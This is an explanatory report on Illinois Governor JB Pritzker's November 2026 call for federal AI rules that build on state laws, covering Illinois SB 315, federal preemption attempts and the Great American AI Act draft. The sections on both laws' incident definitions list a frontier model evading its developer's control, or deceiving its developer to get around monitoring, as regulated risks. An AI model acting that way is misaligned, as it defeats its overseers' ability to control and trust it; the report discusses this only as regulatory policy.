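# JB Pritzker's November 2026 call for federal AI regulation

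## How AI is regulated in the United States, and what Pritzker asked Congress to change

On 4 November 2026, the day after the US midterm elections, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker published about 200 proposals for the newly elected Congress, in which his fellow Democrats will control both chambers. In one, he asked Congress to set federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring. According to WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026), he wants any federal action to build on what Illinois and other states have already done rather than override it.

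Pritzker has been governor of Illinois since 2019. He won his third term on 3 November, beating the Republican Darren Bailey for the second time, and is the first Democrat to win three terms in that office, according to Kaufmann's *JB Pritzker wins historic third term as Illinois governor* (2026). He may run for president in 2028, but CBS News reported in *Gov. Pritzker thanks supporters after winning third term* (2026) that he was not ready to discuss that race when he met reporters the morning after the election.

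Pritzker's possible candidacy affects how people read the proposals, which he titled "Fighting for Illinois: The Day One Agenda". At the launch, a reporter suggested that the package might be a program for the next Democratic president. Pritzker answered that it was about the next six months, according to the transcript in Miller (2026), *Pritzker unveils ‘Day One’ agenda for Congress*. Most of the agenda has nothing to do with AI. The governor's own announcement, the State of Illinois Newsroom's *Gov. Pritzker Releases “Fighting for Illinois”* (2026), puts wages and health care first and mentions "AI guardrails" in a sentence renewing earlier calls, between immigration reform and abortion rights.

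### State laws in place of a federal one

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. General laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination, still apply when someone uses AI to break them, but Congress has not required developers of the most capable models to assess them for danger, test them or report on them. The closest federal equivalent is the White House Accord, a set of commitments that six AI companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and nonbinding, as WTTW News reported.

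State legislatures have moved faster, often on one use of AI at a time. In 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Capitol Fax (2025), an Illinois political news site, covered the ban alongside guidance that employers using AI in recruiting should check whether their tools disadvantage applicants of a certain race, gender or age.

The state laws that matter most to Pritzker's condition are broader. They concern frontier models, which JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes as the most advanced and most expensive AI models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Illinois law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need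 a little over three years to do that many. Because the threshold measures the size of the training run, a regulator can apply it without first judging how dangerous the finished model is. The threshold is somewhat crude, however, because a smaller training run could also produce a model with dangerous abilities.

Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois law on frontier models, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had such laws. At the signing, Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." Capitol News Illinois reported that the three states hold roughly 20% of the country's population but, by lawmakers' estimates, about 40% of its AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice. The reasoning is that a developer that sells nationwide will not want to run different safety procedures in different states.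 The lawmakers have an interest in a high estimate, but the argument would hold with a lower one, because few developers of frontier models could afford not to sell in California and New York.

Even some supporters of the state laws criticize this arrangement. Daniel Didech, a Democratic state representative in Illinois, told Capitol News Illinois that he would prefer strong federal rules on catastrophic risk to 50 different state laws. He thought states had "no choice but to try to fill in the gaps" while the federal government took no meaningful steps. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, is concerned that states will pass conflicting laws on frontier models, chatbots, and uses such as education and therapy, and that companies will bear the cost of complying with all of them. A legislator who wants stricter rules and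 an industry representative who wants simpler ones can both favor a federal law, but whether they could favor the same one depends largely on what it does to existing state laws.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the power of federal law to displace state law on the same matter. It comes from the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme when the two conflict. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly by stating in a statute which kinds no longer apply. If it doesn't, the courts decide, and they may set aside a state law when nobody could obey both laws at once or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

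A president has weaker tools than Congress for removing state laws. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and several of the laws he objected to were in Illinois. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to review state AI laws and sue over them, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump order limiting AI regulation*. The order did not itself invalidate any of those laws, and the lawsuits could fail. Congress could override state laws directly by passing an act, so a governor who wants federal AI rules would also worry that they might displace his state's own.

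Federal rules can leave states more or less freedom to set their own. Suppose a state requires AI developers to undergo a yearly safety audit, and Congress then passes a law that requires one every two years.

If the federal law is a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, the state's yearly audit rule still applies, and every second audit also satisfies the federal law. If the federal law is a ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed, the yearly rule no longer applies, and developers there need an audit only every two years. In a neighboring state that never had an audit law, developers now need an audit every two years under either kind of federal law. A ceiling can therefore raise the standard in most of the country while lowering it in the few states that acted first.

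If Congress doesn't specify in the bill whether it overrides state laws, a developer could obey both laws by holding yearly audits. A company that wanted to escape the state's rule would therefore have to persuade a court that yearly audits frustrate the purpose of the federal law. That question might take years to resolve, so both supporters and opponents of state laws have reason to want Congress to settle it in the bill.

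In these terms, Pritzker asked for a floor. The federal minimum wage, which he also wants Congress to raise, works the same way, since states may set a higher wage and many do. A floor would address Didech's complaint about federal inaction, but it would do much less for Stokes because each state could still add its own requirements. A ceiling would give companies the single rulebook they want, but it would leave only the federal standard in place, even if that standard was weak or Congress was slow to update it. The choice therefore depends a good deal on how much one trusts Congress to write a strong rule and keep it current. Congress's record on AI so far gives states little reason to leave regulation to it.

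### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

In midterm elections, held halfway through a president's four-year term, voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. In 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers from Republicans.

By 4 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, reported. That put them 87 ahead of the Republicans, who had 173, with two races still uncalled. Neither party had won a House majority that large since the Democrats took 267 seats in 1990. In the Senate, Democrats gained nine seats and will hold 56 of 100, a count that includes two independents who sit with them. It is their largest Senate majority since 2009, according to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*

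Smith (2026) observed in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, and it would be hard to read the result as voters' instruction on how to regulate it. The election did change who decides which bills come to a vote.

The new 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date set by the Twentieth Amendment. The date could move, according to Congress Countdown, a website that tracks the calendar, because 3 January is a Sunday and the amendment lets Congress choose another day by law. The outgoing Congress, which has Republican majorities, can still pass laws until 3 January.

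### What a bill needs to become law

A bill has to pass the House and the Senate in identical form and then avoid or survive a presidential veto. The House is now the easiest step for Democrats, who could lose 42 of their own members on a vote and still have 218, a majority of the full chamber, without Republican help. In recent years majorities were so thin that a handful of members could hold up a bill, and Lee quotes Georgetown political scientist Michele Swers on how much influence that gave small groups within a party.

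Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because of the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate on it. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats would be four short even if all 56 voted together. In Greene's article, the political scientist Gregory Wawro of Columbia University warned against expecting them to do so. Several of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas.

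*Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) describes ways around the 60-vote requirement. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes, need only 51 votes, but strict rules limit what Congress may put in them. A requirement that AI developers test their models is neither a tax nor spending, so it would be a poor fit. Most nominations also need only a simple majority, but that does not help a party pass laws.

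Democrats could instead abolish the 60-vote rule through the "nuclear option", in which a simple majority of 51 senators sets a new precedent. They have enough seats to do this but disagree about whether they should. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who called the filibuster anti-democratic, challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats and lost on 1 December. Schumer has refused to take a position on the change since the election. Andy Kim of New Jersey called it a "double-edged sword" and wants to try other routes first. The rule was still in place as of the leadership vote.

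A smaller reform could matter more for an issue like AI, where support does not always follow party lines. In October, Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Steve Daines released a package that would generally keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. The package needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want a decision before Daines leaves the Senate in January.

President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, the same month the 120th Congress ends, so practically every bill that Congress passes will go to him. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Mesa argues that Democrats therefore have little reason to fight over the filibuster before the 2028 election, because even without it, Trump could still veto most of their bills.

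| Step | Votes needed | Seats Democrats hold | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. The two uncalled House races could lower the 30 to 28. Ordinary bargaining can win over four Republican senators, but eleven of them and 30 House Republicans would oppose a president of their own party only on an issue where Republicans had already broken with him.

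A bill also becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. A housing bill became law this way in 2026. Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, who stood beside Pritzker at the launch, said the bill had passed with overwhelming support from both parties and that Trump had been "too afraid" to sign or veto it. She proposed spending the next two years sending him bills and daring him to veto them. Pritzker was more conciliatory that day. He thought that a president whose policies had just lost an election might be willing to compromise, and that Trump might even agree with some of the agenda.

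## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, May 2025 to June 2026

Pritzker had a practical reason to attach a condition to his request. For most of the previous eighteen months, people in Washington who called for a national AI standard had mainly wanted to stop states from setting their own. Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried four times to do this between May 2025 and March 2026, and offered the states very little in return. In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members offered much more, including audits and fines, but their draft would still have overridden the Illinois law on frontier models.

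### The budget bill and the defense bill

The first attempt was a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that the House passed in May 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that make AI easier to build or use. Automated decision systems can include ordinary software that screens job applicants, so the moratorium would have covered much more than frontier models. General laws, such as those against fraud, would have survived. The moratorium was neither a floor nor a ceiling because it came with no federal standard. Congress would have replaced the blocked state laws with "essentially nothing", as the legal researcher Charlie Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something*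 (2026).

Supporters had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill to get around the filibuster. To fit the rules for such bills, the Senate Commerce Committee tied it to federal broadband money, so a state that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The committee collected endorsements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. In that collection, Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group, praised the committee for "threading the budgetary needle on AI preemption," and Americans for Prosperity argued that a patchwork of state laws would crush startups and that a pause would keep the country competitive.

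Some senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years. That compromise failed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Opposition was somewhat weaker than the count suggests, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the Senate effort, also voted for removal once the provision was going to lose. Still, Republicans could not assemble a majority for it despite holding 53 seats.

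Supporters tried again in November with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Because Congress passes it every year, members often attach unrelated provisions that might fail on their own. That month Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI instead of 50 state regimes (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). House Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December, and the defense bill passed without it. Neither chamber voted on a final text of the provision, so its scope is uncertain.

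### The executive order of December 2025

With Congress unwilling to act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. He gave three reasons for acting against state AI laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups; some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders. His only named example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make models produce false results.

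Besides setting up the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state laws, Trump used federal funding to pressure states. He gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws could still get money to build networks from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections, but not the program's funds for other purposes. Other agencies had to consider putting similar conditions on their own grants. A state that already had an offending law could still receive one of those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. This would suspend the law without a court ruling against it.

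The threat to broadband money depended on the list, which the Commerce Department was due to produce by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In May, the department still had not published it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay also affected another part of the order, which required the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws. It could significantly affect Illinois, since SB 315 requires developers to publish safety information.

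The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also missed its 11 March deadline. Trump had told it to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". In July the commission proposed a statement under which it would pursue companies that secretly steer their systems toward aims the user did not ask for, including ideological ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). By then Colorado had repealed the provision Trump objected to, reported Stateline, a news service that covers state government.

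### What an executive order can do to a state law

Critics of the order point out that a president's instructions, unlike federal statutes, do not take precedence over state law. A president can direct federal officials and use powers that Congress has already granted, but he cannot cancel an Illinois statute by order, because Congress has passed no AI law for the statute to conflict with. Federal agencies' regulations can likewise displace state law only where Congress has authorized the agencies to write them. The digital rights group EFF (2026) made this argument against the FTC's proposal, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) added that the commission had not shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying a state law.

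The administration's reply is in the order itself. Trump told the task force to argue in court that particular state laws are already illegal, and did not claim to void any himself. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment. Trump also wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and said the order would check the most excessive state laws until then.

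Making this reply means conceding most of what the critics say about presidential power. It doesn't settle whether particular state laws are vulnerable in court, but the interstate commerce argument against them looks fairly weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farms in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. By the same reasoning, Illinois can probably set some conditions on AI models from California.

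The conditions on funding have a similar weakness, because an agency cannot add a condition that Congress did not authorize. Trump allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". But a state that depends on a grant may not want to spend years in court to establish what the law allows.

Illinois leaders responded that they "won't back down", according to a Daily Herald headline. Trump had not named any Illinois law in the order, but "onerous" was vague enough to cover several. The legislature then passed another AI regulation bill, SB 315, which was awaiting Pritzker's signature in early June 2026.

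### The lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department took its first concrete step under the order in April 2026, when it asked to join a lawsuit against Colorado, according to Whitford (2026), in *US DOJ targets Colorado after Trump urges state AI law crackdown*. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, had sued the state on 9 April over the law that Trump had named, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The department asked to join two weeks later, and the court agreed. The department argued that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department did not respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work that the order had called for.

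Jenner & Block reported that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it. The legislature then replaced the law with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 after companies complained. But Trump got much of what he wanted without the department having to win the case.

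In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. The legislature had passed the ban almost unanimously. In its filing, the department cited Trump's order and objected that the law was broader than federal law because it would apply even to an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This was a smaller step than in Colorado. The department did not become a party to the case or take a position on whether the judge should block the law while the case continued, The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reported. The law had taken effect on 1 August as planned.

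Neither case concerns a law on catastrophic risk, so neither directly tests how SB 315 would fare. In November 2026 the department set up another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The White House proposal of March 2026

Trump's order also told two White House advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The proposal had to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most matters concerning data centers, and how state governments buy and use AI. The task force could still challenge state laws on these subjects.

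The White House released its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. In *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the administration wanted to ban state AI laws while also urging Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for AI companies over harm to children. That combination made the proposal hard to sell to Democrats, who thought it offered too little protection to justify giving up state laws. Congress has not enacted the proposal, so it has no legal force.

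### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a more serious proposal, the Great American AI Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favored stricter oversight of AI, agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, according to Bullock. The proposal was a discussion draft, which members publish to collect comments before they introduce a bill. It was 269 pages long and also covered education, jobs and cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

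The sponsors based the frontier provisions closely on the state laws, in places almost word for word. The provisions use the same computing threshold for a frontier model and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A large developer would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework would explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, what level of risk it will accept, how it decides to deploy a model, including inside the company, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy the model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report with each new frontier model, describing its intended uses and the results of risk assessments.

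Under the draft, a developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, or 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that New York and Illinois generally allow 72 hours. Unlike the state laws, the draft defines incidents to include those that have not yet harmed anyone and to exclude cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring.

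The audits go further than anything the states require. Each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor licensed by CAISI within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework and judge whether the framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second check matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which he says meets California's requirements with a framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

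Licensing would also address auditors' incentive to be lenient. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors who want more business have a reason to go easy on them. Companies would pay under the federal draft too, but CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's license. CAISI would need many more staff to do this, and the draft would authorize $100 million a year for it, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

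Under the scheme, however, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the problems the auditor found. Bullock noted that Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to close this gap. He also warned that the results would depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

A developer that broke the safety rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. One that filed a required report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties may still be weaker, because the state laws do not clearly limit how much a continuing violation can cost in one day. Whether they are weaker would depend on how courts count violations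 under the state laws.

### What "federalizing" a state law means

In exchange for these rules, the draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI once a model is deployed. The draft would also preserve laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights laws, and the right to sue over defective products.

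Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" three state laws on frontier models (SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53) and used "preempt" only for two other California laws. The sponsors use "federalize" to mean that Congress would make the state laws' main requirements national and let state attorneys general help enforce them. Roll Call reported that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Trahan's office, uses "Federalization" in the heading of Section 121 but "preempts" in its explanation of how the section affects state laws on AI development.

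Under the bill, Illinois's attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the federal law but not for breaking SB 315. The state legislature could not restore the 72-hour deadline or add a new safety test for models in training. Trahan's office argues that with several enforcers, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the federal government could freeze and override a state's lawsuit by filing its own. An administration that wanted to go easy on a developer could, in principle, use that power to end a tougher state case.

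It is also unclear how many other state laws the draft would override. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing the goals of training, training the model, adjusting it afterwards and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Some laws that seem to be about the use of AI could also regulate these steps. For example, a ban on chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves applies to a product already in use, but a company might have to train its model differently to comply.

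Courts could look only at such a law's wording and let it stand if it did not mention development, or they could look at its effect and strike it down if complying forced companies to change how they develop models. Bullock expects courts to look at effects, and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on pork sales. A federal statute already barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. The federal statute largely explains why California lost that case but won the one in 2023. The Great American AI Act would give AI companies a similar statute to rely on.

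The table sets out what the sponsors and Bullock expect the draft to do to particular laws.

| State law | What it covers | Expected effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, New York RAISE Act, California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | "Federalized" (Trahan's office) |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Preempted (Trahan's office) |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video | Partly preempted (Trahan's office) |
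| Texas TRAIGA | Developing AI for banned purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly preempted (Bullock) |
| Colorado SB 189 | Replacement for the law that xAI challenged | Almost certainly preempted (Bullock) |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Child safety in chatbots | Uncertain (Bullock) |

Bullock also expects the draft to preempt some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, although Trahan's office lists consumer privacy among the areas the draft would preserve. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

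### Objections to the draft, and the sponsors' answers

Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling and prevent states from responding to new harms. He said states had protected families from technology companies over the past two decades while Congress stalled. ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

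Obernolte and Trahan answered this in a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that because developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, a handful of state laws leaves most Americans without protection of their own. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote. They also limited the preemption to three years so that Congress would have to return to the subject. If Congress did not renew it, the federal rules would remain as a minimum that states could exceed.

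The preemption would last three years, which is short for a federal law but a long time in AI development. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable and their dangers harder to deny. He regards the existing state laws as a foundation for stronger ones. Congress might also renew the preemption without strengthening the federal rules, leaving the country with a standard designed for the models of 2026. The sponsors can partly answer this concern, because the Commerce Department could update definitions and set minimum standards by regulation, but that would help only if the department chose to use its powers.

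Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was more sympathetic. He praised the sponsors for working across party lines and for taking catastrophic risk and loss of control seriously. But he argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection.

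The sponsors replied that states would keep most of those laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it would preserve the ability of "states and parents to protect children" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She would largely be right if courts looked only at the wording of state laws, but Steinhauser's concern would be justified if they looked at effects, since some child safety laws could be preempted and the draft offers little to replace them. The sponsors could settle much of this by listing the laws they want to displace. Bullock thinks that if preemption clearly covered only the three frontier laws and future ones like them, most of the AI safety groups opposing the draft would support it or at least be neutral.

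State lawmakers from both parties were less open to compromise. In a 16 June letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked Congress to reject the preemption. They wrote that the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The criticism is fair for laws on training data, which the draft would replace with little or nothing, but wrong for frontier safety, where the federal rules would be stricter in some ways. Seventeen Illinois legislators signed, including Edly-Allen and even Didech, who favors strong federal rules.

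A coalition letter from the same month made a request similar to Pritzker's in November. The signers wrote, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). They also wrote that Congress should not take away state laws until it could offer far stronger protections in each area.

Events that month provided the best argument against rejecting the draft outright. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock argued that without a law on frontier AI, the government would keep improvising like this, using powers meant for other purposes and giving the company no due process. State laws cannot fill that gap, because states lack the federal government's expertise and its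 responsibility for national security. He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, and wanted Congress to narrow the preemption and pass the rest.

Even that version would have faced resistance from the White House, which had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would not have met Pritzker's condition either, because SB 315 would be one of the few state laws still preempted if Congress overrode only laws on frontier models. That narrower preemption would keep the chatbot and privacy laws that other critics worry about losing.

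## The Illinois law on frontier AI, spring to July 2026

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mostly regulates what developers of frontier models write down, publish and report. A large developer must publish its procedures for dealing with catastrophic risk, follow them, and hire an outsider each year to check that it has. The act does not require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model, or give the state power to stop a release.

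### How the bill passed

SB 315 had been in the legislature since January 2025 when senators replaced its entire text with the AI safety act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. They passed it on 21 May 2026. The House passed it unanimously the following week, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

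No House Republican opposed the bill, less than six months after Trump had ordered his administration to fight state AI laws. Some Senate Republicans objected, but the party did not emphasize their objections. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), published a week after the signing, summarizes the law neutrally.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The large developers would have preferred a federal framework and worried about inconsistent state rules. But Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting "aligned frameworks". Complying with three nearly identical laws takes a company little more work than complying with one. California already required large developers to publish a safety framework, so much of SB 315 would have been familiar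 to them. Their support is therefore stronger evidence of how closely the states had copied each other than of the companies' willingness to accept new burdens.

Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on 6 July. He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and had not done so because many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". His account of the industry is incomplete, since Anthropic had sent representatives to the ceremony. But he was already asking for a federal law modelled on the Illinois law four months before the Day One Agenda.

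### Who the law covers

Under the Act, anyone outside government who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

The Act's $500 million threshold applies to all of a company's annual revenue, though Dougherty describes it as applying to the revenue a model generates. A carmaker with revenue above the threshold would count as large if it trained a frontier model, even if the model earned nothing. An AI startup that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue would fall below it, even if its model were more dangerous.

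The computing threshold is harder to avoid because the total includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run. If a developer stopped the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and then used 2 × 10^25 more on further training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model.

Illinois also barred its own cities from regulating frontier models. Section 35 makes such regulation "an exclusive power and function of the State", which overrides the home rule powers that let places such as Chicago pass many of their own laws. Pritzker opposes Congress placing roughly the same restriction on Illinois. Supporters of federal preemption argue that a single rulebook is easier to follow than dozens of separate ones, and Illinois lawmakers could defend Section 35 on the same grounds.

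### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A risk counts under the Act only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Some news reports, including Dougherty's, incorrectly give the property damage threshold as $1 million. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

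- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that people could find in a similar form without an AI model.

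This definition does not seem to cover a human hacker who uses a model to plan and carry out an attack, directing it throughout. The weapons clause does not mention cyberweapons, and the cyberattack clause applies only when no human is meaningfully in charge. The gap is significant because many of the lawmakers' worries in 2026 were about hacking. At the signing, Didech, the bill's House sponsor, alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities.

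Didech also said that the harms were not theoretical, and mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. Neither case would probably meet the Act's definition. A shooting by someone who had talked to a chatbot would not count as an AI model acting without oversight. The attack on the utility would count only if the model had acted largely on its own and the potential damage was large enough. Both cases are good evidence that AI can contribute to serious harm, but the law is about rarer and much larger disasters.

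### What developers must publish and report

The main document is the frontier AI framework, which only large developers have to write. It must cover ten topics, nearly the same ones as in the June House draft, but each developer decides how to address them. One company could treat a model as dangerous once it can help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, and another could wait until it can help someone with no training. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

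All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to report little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They can include all of this in the longer document that many companies already publish with a new model.

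A transparency report is due only when a company releases a model, so it would not cover one kept for internal use. Large developers must therefore also send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from public records requests.

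The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

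Only the last kind can occur before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, this definition would not require the developer to report the theft to Illinois. This is strange, because officials could do most to prevent harm in the days just after the theft.

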